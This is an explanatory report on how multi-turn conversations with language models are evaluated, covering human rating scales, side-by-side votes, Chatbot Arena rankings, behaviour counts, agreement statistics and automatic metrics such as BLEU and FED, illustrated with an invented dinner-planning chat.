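# Measuring the quality of multi-turn conversations with language models: response quality, context retention and engagement

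## Turns, conversations and the vocabulary of scoring

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Most people encounter these models as chat assistants. The user types something, the assistant replies, and often the user then adds a detail or changes a plan and the assistant tries again. Researchers call this a multi-turn conversation. Evaluating one means assigning numbers to how well it went. This is hard because "well" might refer to the replies, to the assistant's grasp of what the user said ten minutes ago, or to the user's mood at the end, and a conversation can score high on one of these and low on another.

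A turn is one message by either party. An exchange is a user's message plus the assistant's reply, so it has two turns. Published work isn't consistent about this. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026), a proposal for scoring dialogue automatically, counts a prompt and its reply as one turn, so a ten-turn conversation has twenty messages.

### An invented conversation

The following conversation never took place. It is short, and it goes wrong in ordinary ways.

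1. The user is planning a dinner for six and mentions that one guest has a nut allergy. The assistant acknowledges this.
2. The user asks for a vegetarian main course. The assistant suggests a mushroom risotto.
3. The user sets a budget of 60 euros. The assistant confirms that the risotto fits.
4. The user asks for a starter. The assistant suggests a tomato soup.
5. The user raises the budget to 80 euros. The assistant accepts the new figure.
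6. The user asks for a dessert. The assistant proposes an almond cake.
7. The user points out the allergy. The assistant offers a lemon sorbet instead, and checks the cost of the menu against 60 euros.
8. The user asks for a shopping list. The assistant gives it and adds three offers of further help. The user leaves without replying.

As is typical, the user never states the whole request at once. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists five patterns that a model has to handle across turns. Three occur in the dinner example: the user expands the task (a starter, then a dessert), adds constraints (vegetarian, 60 euros) and refines an earlier instruction (80 euros instead of 60). The other two are a vague opening request that the assistant has to clarify, and a tone or role that it has to maintain throughout.

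### What the model receives at each turn

Unlike a cook who heard about the allergy, a chat model does not remember it from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the interface is stateless by default. It keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's program sends the full conversation each time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise describes each request for text as independent and stateless. Both companies will also store the conversation for the developer (at Anthropic this is still in beta). That saves some programming, but the model still has to process the earlier messages, and OpenAI still charges for them as input.

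When the user asks for a dessert in exchange 6, the model's input contains eleven messages, the ten earlier ones and the new request. The reply about almond cake becomes the twelfth. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each reply becomes part of a future input, so when the user objects, the input includes the reply about the cake along with the earlier messages.

The assistant's mistakes stay in the text from which it produces its next reply. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Huang and colleagues (2026) left out or condensed the assistant's earlier turns and found that errors in those turns can carry over into later ones. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models that go wrong early tend not to recover.

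Information can also be in the input without having any effect. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the amount of text grows, a problem known as context rot. Sometimes the information is missing from the input, because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). When a conversation outgrows that limit, a chat application may drop the oldest messages, which would remove the nut allergy first, or replace older turns with a summary of the kind that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* covers. But eight short exchanges come nowhere near filling a modern context window, so in the almond cake example the allergy was in the input and had no effect.

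Earlier conversation can change a model's reply even when the request doesn't depend on it. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) took requests from AlpacaEval, a standard test of single answers, and put each one at the end of a conversation on related topics, with up to eight user messages in all. The request meant the same thing with or without the conversation, and every model received the same prewritten assistant messages. A judge model compared each reply with a fixed answer that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had given to the request alone. After a correction for length, GPT-5 Chat won 88.5% of these comparisons when it received the request alone and 83.5% when the conversation came first. The smaller GPT-5 Nano scored about the same in both cases, with 68.0% for the request alone and 68.2% with the conversation.

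Graf and colleagues also compared each model's reply with that model's own answer to the request alone. The reply won less than half the time for nine of the ten models, including GPT-5 Nano. The losses against the fixed answer are modest, but the earlier messages in these conversations were only background. The dinner is a harder case, because whether a dessert is acceptable depends on what the user said five exchanges earlier.

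### What a score for one reply misses

A rater who reads only exchange 6, a request for a dessert and a recipe for almond cake, would have good reason to give it a high mark. The recipe is on topic, clear and (if the quantities are right) correct. But anyone who has read the first message would know that it could put a guest in hospital. The fault in exchange 7 is less obvious. The assistant may add up the prices correctly, but it compares the total with a limit that the user has already replaced.

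Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Single-Turn* that much of the early testing of language models concentrated on isolated prompts. The first multi-turn test sets were short. MT-Bench, a widely used one from 2023, has 80 two-turn dialogues, and current models score above 9 out of 10 on it.

Longer tests find more failures. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark with conversations of 12 to 76 turns, includes a test similar to the almond cake example. The user mentions a cat early on and asks for flowers for the home more than forty turns later. A model that overlooks the cat may recommend lilies, which are toxic to cats. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 22 model configurations, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. That figure doesn't carry over to ordinary chats, because Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly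 for their difficulty for models. It does show that strong models still have this weakness.

Shil and Samui list six ways a reply can fail. It can contradict an earlier fact, change a value already given, reverse an earlier relation ("increases" becomes "decreases"), move to a topic unrelated to what came before, silently drop an earlier commitment, or fail to address the current message. A rater who reads one exchange at a time can reliably catch only the last of these, because the others depend on earlier parts of the conversation.

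Researchers use the names for these failures inconsistently. Shil and Samui use "drift" for a topic that wanders off. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), which uses a logic solver to check models' answers, applies the term to an answer that is consistent in itself but ignores something already settled. By that definition, the almond cake is drift. After the researchers gave the models structured feedback, outright contradiction became rare, and the remaining errors were overwhelmingly drift.

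The term "forgetting" needs the same care, because a model can break a rule that it can still restate. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave models a standing rule, continued the conversation, and then split it into two branches. The model had to answer the user's next request in one branch and restate the rule in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could restate the rule but did not follow it. Without one weak model that accounted for a large part of the failures, the share was still 84.4%. Asking an assistant whether it remembers a user's allergy is therefore a poor test of whether it will suggest a safe dessert.

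### What to measure, and how

*Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2017 to 2025, divides the field into what to evaluate and how to evaluate it. The first category covers task completion, response quality, user experience, memory and context retention, and planning and tool use, such as searching the web. The second separates annotation-based methods, in which people label material or write expected answers in advance, from annotation-free methods, which need no such labels and either score one reply at a time or compare several. The division is useful because people easily confuse the two questions. A memory score might come from a human reader, a string-matching program or another language model, and each of these could also score other qualities.

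For a plain chat like the dinner, the "what" comes down to a few qualities. *Response quality* is how relevant, correct, coherent, helpful and natural the replies are. *Context retention* is whether the assistant remembers, updates and correctly uses what the user said earlier. *Engagement* is how much and how long people use a system, and evaluators measure it from behaviour, such as the number of messages or return visits. *Engagingness*, by contrast, is a rater's judgement of how interesting or enjoyable a conversation was. *Satisfaction* is the user's own judgement of whether the conversation met their need, which the user may state or an evaluator may have to infer.

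The dinner conversation shows how these measures can differ. Most of the replies are fine when read one by one, so an average of eight marks for response quality would look healthy. Context retention is bad, with two lapses in eight exchanges, one of them dangerous. Engagement looks good if measured by the number of messages, but partly because the user needed an extra exchange to correct the almond cake. Satisfaction is unknown. The user left with a shopping list, and may have stopped writing because the job was done or because they no longer trusted the assistant with the menu.

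Evaluators can score each reply in its context (turn-level scoring) or give a single score to the whole conversation (conversation-level scoring). Either kind of score can come from several places:

- Human raters are the traditional source. A participant rates a conversation they had themselves, while an observer rates one they have only read, and an observer may well miss an allergy that the participant cares about a great deal.
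- A program can compare the model's reply with a reference, meaning a reply that someone wrote or chose in advance.
- An LLM judge is a language model with instructions to score or compare replies, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria such as "does the dessert contain nuts?"
- Usage logs record what people did: how long they stayed, where they rephrased a request, whether they came back.

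Simulated users are language models that play the user's part. They supply conversations cheaply and in bulk, but the conversations still need a separate scorer.

None of these sources is reliable by default. To illustrate how an LLM judge compares two replies, Guan and colleagues use an invented user who wants a five-day itinerary for Paris. The judge has the whole conversation in its prompt, yet it picks a reply that proposes seven days starting in Rome, on the grounds that this reply is more comprehensive. The example is not experimental evidence, but it illustrates how a judge could overlook a user's requirements even with the full context.

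### How far two sets of scores agree

An automatic score is useful to the extent that it matches the scores people would give, and those are useful to the extent that people agree with one another. Most measurements of this agreement use one of three statistics.

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when two sets of scores fall on a rising straight line. If human raters give four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, a metric that gives them 10, 20, 30 and 40 has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the raters. A metric that gives 10, 11, 12 and 90 ranks the conversations in the same order but spaces them unevenly, so its correlation is 0.79.

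Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks of the scores. It depends only on their order, so the metric with the odd spacing gets a perfect 1. A metric that instead swaps the best two conversations gets 0.8. Researchers compute both statistics either across single conversations (instance-level) or across the average scores of whole models (system-level), and the instance-level and system-level results can differ a lot.

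Neither correlation is sensitive to the general level of the scores. A metric that gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 where the raters gave 1, 2, 3 and 4 correlates perfectly with them and never once gives the same score. When the scores are labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", what matters is whether two raters chose the same one, and some of that will happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

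Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through an example in which two obstetricians label 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. One calls 6 of them abnormal, the other calls 9 abnormal, and they agree on 17, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance they would both say "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 of the time and both say "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 of the time, so pₑ is 0.52. Kappa is then 0.33 / 0.48, or 0.69.

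Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each read the same 100 replies and flag five as contradicting something earlier, but never the same five. They agree on 90 replies, slightly fewer than the 90.5 expected by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero despite 90% agreement.

Zhu and Yuan had two trained annotators label whether 80 model outputs kept to a standing rule. The annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for rules about role or persona and 0.82 for logical rules. The LLM judge that did the rest of the scoring reached 0.91 and 0.84 against the annotators' consensus, and it tended to be a little stricter than they were when a model only partly kept its persona.

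## The qualities people are asked to rate

One of the best-known lists of conversational qualities has only two items. It comes from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which presented Meena, Google's chatbot for open-ended small talk. Crowd workers (people paid to do short online tasks) answered two yes-or-no questions about each reply: does it make sense in context, and if so, is it specific to that context?

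A reply fails the sensibleness question if anything about it seems off, such as being confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. Safe but empty replies fail the specificity question. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would also fit dozens of other remarks, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The final score, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), is the mean of the percentages of replies rated sensible and specific.

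Workers are asked whether a reply is specific as well as sensible because vague replies can score well on sensibleness alone. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers found 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the time. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were, so averaging the two scores correctly put DialoGPT ahead, at 51% to 35%.

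Workers often disagreed even on these two plain questions. They agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works with more than two raters, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. The Meena team tried further questions in pilot studies but dropped them, because the extra ones added no information and the more subjective ones lowered agreement. Google still added a third, very subjective label, interestingness, for Meena's successor, LaMDA.

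### From two questions to eight

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), published a year before Meena, used a longer questionnaire than Meena's evaluation. Crowd workers held a short get-to-know-you chat with one of 28 versions of a chatbot, or with another person, and then answered these questions about their partner, who appears in the questionnaire as "this user".

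| Quality | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | How much did you enjoy talking to this user? | from not at all to a lot |
| Interestingness | How interesting or boring did you find this conversation? | from very boring to very interesting |
| Inquisitiveness | How much did the user try to get to know you? | from no questions to too many |
| Listening | How much did the user seem to pay attention to what you said? | from ignoring everything to constant attention |
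| Avoiding repetition | How repetitive was this user? | from constant repetition to always something new |
| Fluency | How naturally did this user speak English? | from very unnatural to very natural speech |
| Making sense | How often did this user say something which did NOT make sense? | from no sense at all to perfect sense |
| Humanness | Do you think this user is a bot or a human? | from definitely a bot to definitely a human |

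People rate most qualities on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is best. For inquisitiveness, the ideal answer is 3, because the top option means too many questions.

Rating many qualities separately was useful in at least two ways. The best chatbots scored close to humans on engagingness but far below them on humanness, so people enjoyed talking to something they recognised as a program. The ratings also revealed a trade-off that a single quality score would have hidden. Workers enjoyed the conversation most when about 66% of the chatbot's messages contained a question, but they rated it the best listener at about 49%. In the human conversations, 29% of messages contained a question.

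*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) reviewed 20 papers on chatbots and sorted the dimensions that their human raters had judged. Later researchers adopted the resulting set of eight: consistency, emotional understanding, engagingness, grammaticality, informativeness, proactivity, relevance and overall quality. Asking about grammar was reasonable in 2020, but it would waste raters' time now.

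### What users judge when they want something done

All of these lists come from small talk, but someone planning a dinner wants a menu, and charming conversation is at best a bonus. *Assessing Interaction Quality in Human–AI Dialogue* (Marconi, Longo and Cabitza, 2026) covers a much wider range of uses. It reviews 125 studies, published between 2017 and 2025, in which people used text or voice agents in healthcare, education, customer service and other settings and then gave their opinions. It sorts these judgements into three layers.

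The first group of qualities is pragmatic and covers whether the agent is easy to use, gets the task done and can hold a conversation competently. The second is social and affective, and covers warmth, the sense of dealing with a social partner, and whether the timing of the exchange feels right. The third is about accountability and inclusion, and covers whether the agent explains itself usefully, is honest about what it is and where its information comes from, and works for people with different languages and abilities. Marconi and colleagues treat trust as a central dimension in its own right. Trust means that users are willing to be vulnerable to what the agent does because they expect it to be competent, reliable and well-meaning. For example, the host trusts the assistant in this sense when they take its word that a dessert contains no nuts.

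Hardly any of this appears in the chit-chat questionnaires. Nobody asked Meena's raters whether they would rely on it.

The review also shows why task success and user satisfaction should be measured separately. In some of the studies, users were content with an agent that had failed to finish the task, because it was supportive or apologised well. In others, the agent completed the task but the process annoyed them. Users often still call an agent helpful when it admits a misunderstanding and offers a way forward, but they rate it lower when it carries on without acknowledging the mistake. So the dinner assistant may have regained some of the user's approval by replacing the almond cake with a sorbet, then lost it again by using the old budget, if the user noticed.

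Many of these studies use standard questionnaires, commonly the System Usability Scale, which was designed for software in general. Chatbots often score well on it, but several studies found that it can miss qualities specific to dialogue, so researchers have written chatbot-specific replacements such as the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire. Marconi and colleagues use "engagement" for a user's involvement and willingness to continue, which studies often measure by asking users. This is closer to what this report calls engagingness than to engagement measured from behaviour.

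The three layers are a sensible way to sort the literature, but should not be treated as more than that. A single reviewer coded the studies, the search was not meant to be exhaustive, and Marconi and colleagues did not pool any effect sizes because the questionnaires differed so much. The review does not show how much warmth matters compared with competence.

### Scales and side-by-side choices

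The form of the answer matters nearly as much as the question. Raters traditionally use a scale, usually from 1 to 5, which researchers call a Likert scale. It is inexpensive and easy to understand, but one person may give a 3 where another would give a 4. Raters also tend to judge later systems against the first one they see, so scores from different papers are generally not comparable.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found that scale ratings depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because a different mix of workers was online. They avoided this problem by evaluating all their models at the same time. They also found signs of recency bias, as a worker's ratings of the last few replies predicted the final rating of the conversation better than ratings of the early ones did. If that holds generally, a lapse in exchange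 6 of a dinner plan lowers the final rating more than the same lapse in exchange 2.

Raters can instead be asked which of two models is better. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) shows them two complete conversations side by side, each between a person and a different model. Raters ignore the human speakers and choose one of the two models. Unlike a comparison of single replies, this can reveal that a model keeps repeating itself.

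Li and colleagues also tested the wording of the question, which few people had done systematically. They took a pair of conversations in which one speaker was clearly better (a human against a weak, repetitive bot) and asked about 20 workers per wording. For interestingness, 86.7% of workers agreed under the best wording and 69.6% under the worst. For engagingness, the best wording was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", with 87.5% agreement. The caution about wording is sound, but the ranking of wordings is unreliable, because the gap between best and worst is only three or four workers and each task used just one hand-picked pair of conversations.

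Side-by-side choices sometimes find differences that rating scales miss. On conversations about Wikipedia topics, ACUTE-EVAL found a statistically significant difference for 8 pairs of speakers, while scales found one for 6. On the engagingness of get-to-know-you chats, though, scales separated 5 of 9 pairs, and the side-by-side method separated only 3 when it used conversations with people. It separated all 9 when each model talked to itself, which also saves the cost of human partners. But one model that chatted acceptably with people produced much worse conversations with itself, and its scores fell sharply.

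See and colleagues had clearer success with the same idea. Some of their chatbots used rarer, more specific words, but this barely changed their ratings on the interestingness scale. So they showed workers pairs of conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting. Workers preferred the more specific versions to the plainer one in 84.1%, 75.5% and 56.2% of the choices, all significant. One of their explanations is that workers using the scale had been rating how interesting the task was, and a get-to-know-you chat is only so interesting, whoever the other speaker is.

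*Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020), a review of the field, notes that ACUTE-EVAL needs two rounds of human work, one to hold the conversations and one to compare them, although researchers can use the same conversation in many comparisons.

Smith and colleagues ran the fullest contest between the methods. They compared BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot of the period, with three close relatives that they expected to be worse, and counted a method as more sensitive if it made BlenderBot win more often. These are the win rates when the question was about preference:

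| BlenderBot against | Participant picks between two replies at each step | Observer compares two finished conversations | Participant rates the conversation on a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 71% |
| The same model with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 58% |
| A much smaller version | 49% | 56% | 60% |

Choosing between replies was best at detecting a model that talks nonsense, and reading conversations side by side was best at detecting a difference in length. The scale did best on the smaller model, where no method did well. The side-by-side methods took about six hours of work for each pair of models and each question. The scales took 4.4 hours per model for all three questions together, so they take less work for someone who wants to measure several qualities.

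### Voting in public

Chatbot Arena moved the side-by-side choice from the laboratory to a public website, where anyone can use language models for free and vote on them. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which studies the standards of its voters, a visitor writes a prompt and two models chosen by the platform answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

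*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives voters no rubric or list of qualities. It asks only for a preference, because it is hard to get so many different people to apply the same grading standard. Each vote reflects whatever matters to the voter, from correctness to tone to length.

To turn votes into a ranking, the Arena team fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every language model one number. If model A has the score a and model B has the score b, then

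P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so one model's score can be fixed at zero. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 75 of 100. With C's score fixed at 0, the formula gives B a score of ln(75/25), or 1.10. A's score is higher than B's by ln(60/40), or 0.41, which makes it 1.50 when the unrounded values are added. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, even though no one has compared them directly.

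Now 100 votes on A against C come in and A wins only 70. No three numbers can reproduce all three results. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the whole set of votes most likely, and settles on 1.08 for A, 0.86 for B and 0 for C. Those imply win rates of 55% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C. Each differs from the actual votes by five percentage points. The order A, B, C survives, and the information that C does oddly well against A is lost. (The leaderboard also computes a margin of error for every score, and a model ranks below another only if their margins don't overlap.)

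The same loss affects long conversations, because every vote counts once, whether the voter read one reply from each model or ten. How well the leaderboard reflects extended dialogue therefore depends on the share of votes that follow more than one exchange, and that share is small. In January 2024, when the site had collected about 240,000 votes, Chiang and colleagues reported an average of 1.3 turns per conversation, counting a prompt and its replies as one turn. Any conversation that went beyond the first exchange had at least two turns, so at most 30% can have done so.

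LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) gives a later and more direct figure. Multi-turn conversations make up 17.76% of new prompts, counting each voting session once. The data run from April to July 2025, but this breakdown covers only the site's redesigned interface, which launched in late May. The site, now called Arena, has grown a lot since then and reported a total of more than 82 million votes in a 2026 announcement, so the present share could well be different.

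If multi-turn conversations still account for around 18% of votes, then roughly four votes in five concern a single exchange. A model that won 60% of single-exchange comparisons against a rival but only 40% of longer ones would have an overall win rate of about 56%. It would rank above the rival on the leaderboard, even though people who had longer conversations with both usually preferred the rival.

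In longer battles, at least one of the two conversations may also become slightly unnatural from the second exchange on, because the visitor sends the same follow-up message to both models. For example, if Model A has just proposed almond cake and Model B a sorbet, "she's allergic to nuts" is a reasonable objection to A's suggestion but would be puzzling as a reply to B.

### Counting what went wrong

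Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, proposed a method called ABC-Eval, in which raters mark whether each of 16 behaviours is present in each reply. Scales and votes, by contrast, record an overall impression. Raters using ABC-Eval check, for example, whether a reply contradicts something the bot said earlier, contradicts or misremembers something the user said, ignores the last message, repeats itself, gets a fact wrong or reacts badly to someone's emotions. The score for each behaviour is the percentage of replies that show it.

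In the dinner conversation, the assistant contradicts the user in two of its eight replies, the one about the almond cake and the one that checks against 60 euros. The second also contradicts the assistant's acceptance of 80 euros two exchanges earlier. So 25% of the replies contradict the user and 12.5% contradict the assistant's earlier replies. A designer could probably act on these figures more easily than on a rating of "3.4 out of 5 for consistency".

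To find out whether counting works better, Finch and colleagues had students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots, about 30 messages each, and then had outside annotators score all of them by four methods. There were six possible pairs of chatbots, and one test was how many pairs each method could tell apart with 32 conversations per chatbot. For consistency the results were these:

| Method | Median minutes per conversation | Pairs of chatbots told apart, out of six |
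|---|---|---|
| One scale rating for the conversation | 2.8 | 2 |
| Choice between two conversations | 4.4 | 1 |
| Scale rating for every reply | 19.9 | 2 |
| ABC-Eval | 15.2 | 5 by self-contradictions, 3 by repetitions, 1 by contradictions of the user |

ABC-Eval takes far longer than a single rating and somewhat less time than rating every reply. Annotators also agreed with one another more on most of its labels than on the scales or the choices. Agreement was low at first, with an alpha of only 0.18 in a pilot with few, large tasks. Finch and colleagues then split the labels into small groups, and among annotators with graduate education, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. They also added training conversations with known answers, which most workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the usual source of cheap raters, could not pass. The method therefore needs better-paid annotators, and it costs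 more than the minutes per conversation suggest.

Contradicting the user is the failure that matters most for the nut allergy, but the last cell of the table shows that measuring it distinguished only one pair of chatbots. Finch and colleagues suggest that their four chatbots may have had similar rates. Four chatbots are too few to tell whether the measure is weak or the chatbots were alike.

Counting also treats every lapse as equal, so the outdated budget weighs as much as the almond cake.

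Some behaviour counts predict overall quality ratings better than others. Lapses in emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and common sense went with low ratings, while the chatbot's display of knowledge predicted quality poorly. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) kept the nine most informative behaviours and tested how well software could detect them. Finch and colleagues still think the quick scale rating may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality.

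### Ten scores, far fewer facts

A questionnaire with eight questions usually measures fewer than eight distinct qualities. Finch and colleagues checked for overlap by predicting the students' quality ratings from all the other scores, then removing those scores one at a time. Most of the scores from judgements of whole conversations could be removed without making the predictions much worse, because they gave nearly the same information. The behaviour counts and the reply-by-reply ratings were more distinct.

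Smith and colleagues found the same thing. Their workers chose between replies in much the same way whether they were asked which reply they preferred, which sounded more human or which was more interesting. BlenderBot won 48%, 51% and 49% of these choices against the smaller model. The researchers could not say whether the workers read the three questions as one, or whether models that are better in one way tend to be better in all.

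If k ratings all correlate with one another at r, their average is only as precise as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ratings. With ten ratings and an illustrative correlation of 0.7, that is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4 independent ratings.

The dinner conversation shows how this happens. The invented ratings below, each out of 4, are for four of See and colleagues' questions and come from the host who had the conversation and a paid worker who read it afterwards. The second column gives the answer the transcript supports if the options are read literally.

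| Quality | Literal answer | Host | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Making sense | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Listening | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Engagingness | only the host can say | 1 | 3 |

The host is angry about the almonds, and this anger affects the other ratings. A 2 for listening means that the assistant mostly ignored what the user said, but six of the eight replies were fine. The host also takes a point off for the English, which was flawless throughout. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and here it means that all four marks reflect the same mistake, that the assistant forgot the allergy.

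Extra questions can still be useful. See and colleagues found that ratings of engagingness and humanness differed widely, and when Smith and colleagues had workers mark a reply as engaging, human-like or interesting on one screen, interestingness scored well below the other two. They suspect that seeing the questions together helped workers to distinguish them. Extra questions seem to help when they ask about things a rater can point to, one reply at a time, but not when they only add another adjective to the form at the end.

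### The person who was there and the person who read it

The host and the reader in that table also disagree, by 2.0 to 3.5 on average. The reader sees a slip that the user mentions and the assistant corrects at once, but has no personal stake in the dinner. The reader misses the old budget entirely, because someone paid per item has no reason to keep the figure of 80 euros in mind. The reader can also only guess at the answer to a question such as how much "you" enjoyed the conversation.

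There is little evidence on how much this matters in practice, and most of it comes from studies designed to answer other questions. In the most relevant one, Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot with a version that had not been trained on dialogue and often gave replies that made little sense. Participants who chose between replies as they chatted preferred BlenderBot 93% of the time, while observers who compared finished conversations preferred it 70% of the time. Smith and colleagues suspect that people readily notice nonsense when it has just been said to them but can easily skim over it when reading.

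The two methods also differ in that one judges replies and the other whole conversations. The third column of the results partly controls for this, because participants there judged the whole conversation on a scale. Their result for preference was 71%, almost the same as the observers', which suggests that taking part made little difference on that question. But when asked which model sounded more human, participants using a scale favoured BlenderBot 73% of the time and observers only 54%. Taking part seems to help with some questions but not all, since observers saw the difference more clearly in the comparison of reply lengths.

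Before their main study, See and colleagues read 100 examples and concluded that one setting of their chatbot was less likely to ignore the user. The workers who then talked to the chatbot in that setting rated it a slightly worse listener. They also rated it lower on making sense, and See and colleagues guess that they had been more forgiving of slightly nonsensical replies than the workers were. This could be another halo effect, with the lower rating for making sense pulling down the rating for listening.

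Some published comparisons mix the two kinds of rater without drawing attention to it. Meena's headline score of 79% comes from workers who labelled its replies while chatting with it. The human score of 86%, which was Meena's target, comes from outside workers who read conversations between Google volunteers, with five workers voting on each message. Part of the seven-point gap could be due to the difference in raters, but the published scores aren't enough to work out how much.

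## How software scores the quality of replies

Finch and colleagues' annotators needed between three and twenty minutes per conversation, depending on the method. That is too slow for a developer who changes a model every few days and wants to know each time whether its replies improved, so software does most of the routine scoring. The oldest programs compare a reply with one written in advance. Developers now usually have another language model judge the reply, though this method has problems too.

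### Comparing a reply with a reference

BLEU comes from machine translation. It takes the model's reply and a reference, and counts how many of the reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference:

BLEU-N = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the share of the reply's single words that occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to N. The factor b lowers the score of replies that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L, which comes from automatic summarisation, finds the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It calculates what share of each text the series makes up and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares.

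Suppose an evaluator scores two possible replies to the dessert request in exchange 6 of the dinner conversation. The reference reply is "How about a lemon sorbet with fresh berries?"

| Reply | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| How about an almond cake with fresh berries? | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Baked pears with honey would be safe for everyone. | 0 | 0.12 |

The first reply shares five of its eight words with the reference and three of its seven two-word sequences, so its BLEU-2 score is √(5/8 × 3/7), or 0.52. The second shares only the word "with". The dangerous dessert beats the safe one easily. (The most common version of BLEU counts sequences of up to four words. By that measure the almond cake also gets 0, because no four-word sequence matches, unless the software smooths the zeros away.)

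Neither program takes the conversation as input, so the nut allergy can affect the score only through the reference. This reference happens to be nut-free, but it doesn't mention nuts.

BERTScore, from 2019, is less strict about wording. It uses BERT, a language model from Google, to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. The pears would score better under BERTScore, since "pear" is somewhat similar in meaning to "lemon". But so is "almond", and "cake" is close to "sorbet", so the almond cake could well get the higher score again.

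Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which someone suggests going to see a film. The reference reply turns the idea down in favour of something active. A model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing, which is just as reasonable but scores 0 on BLEU. Across a set of Twitter conversations, BLEU, ROUGE and several word-vector metrics correlated only weakly with human ratings, and on technical support chats they did not correlate at all. The weak correlation on Twitter came partly from trivial matches, since the figure for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the". When a reply and its reference differed in length by more than about six words, the average BLEU-2 score dropped by almost half, while the human ratings hardly changed.

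Writing several reference answers helps a little, but there are too many good desserts to list them all. References also depend on a fixed script, whereas in a live conversation the assistant's reply changes what the user says next. A stored answer for exchange 7 is useless if the assistant offered a sorbet in exchange 6 and the script had a different dessert. References are still useful where only one answer is right, such as the total cost of the menu.

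### Predicting the user's reaction

People who get a bad answer often complain. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, turned this into a metric that needs no reference, called FED (for "fine-grained evaluation of dialog"). It uses DialoGPT, the chatbot that had learned from 147 million conversation-like exchanges on Reddit, in the role of the user. For each quality, such as interestingness, they wrote a few positive and negative follow-ups by hand. FED gives DialoGPT the conversation c and the reply r, and computes how probable each follow-up is:

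score = Σ log P(positive follow-up | c, r) − Σ log P(negative follow-up | c, r)

FED scores a reply by comparing the probabilities a language model assigns to positive and negative follow-up messages, which nobody has to send. If "Wow! Very interesting." has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "That's really boring" has 1 in 100,000, the score is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. FED covers eight qualities of single replies and ten of whole conversations, and its overall score is an average of these.

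*Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) simplifies the method. Its metric adds up the log-likelihoods of one fixed set of follow-ups, such as "I don't understand what you are saying", without subtracting one list's likelihoods from another's.

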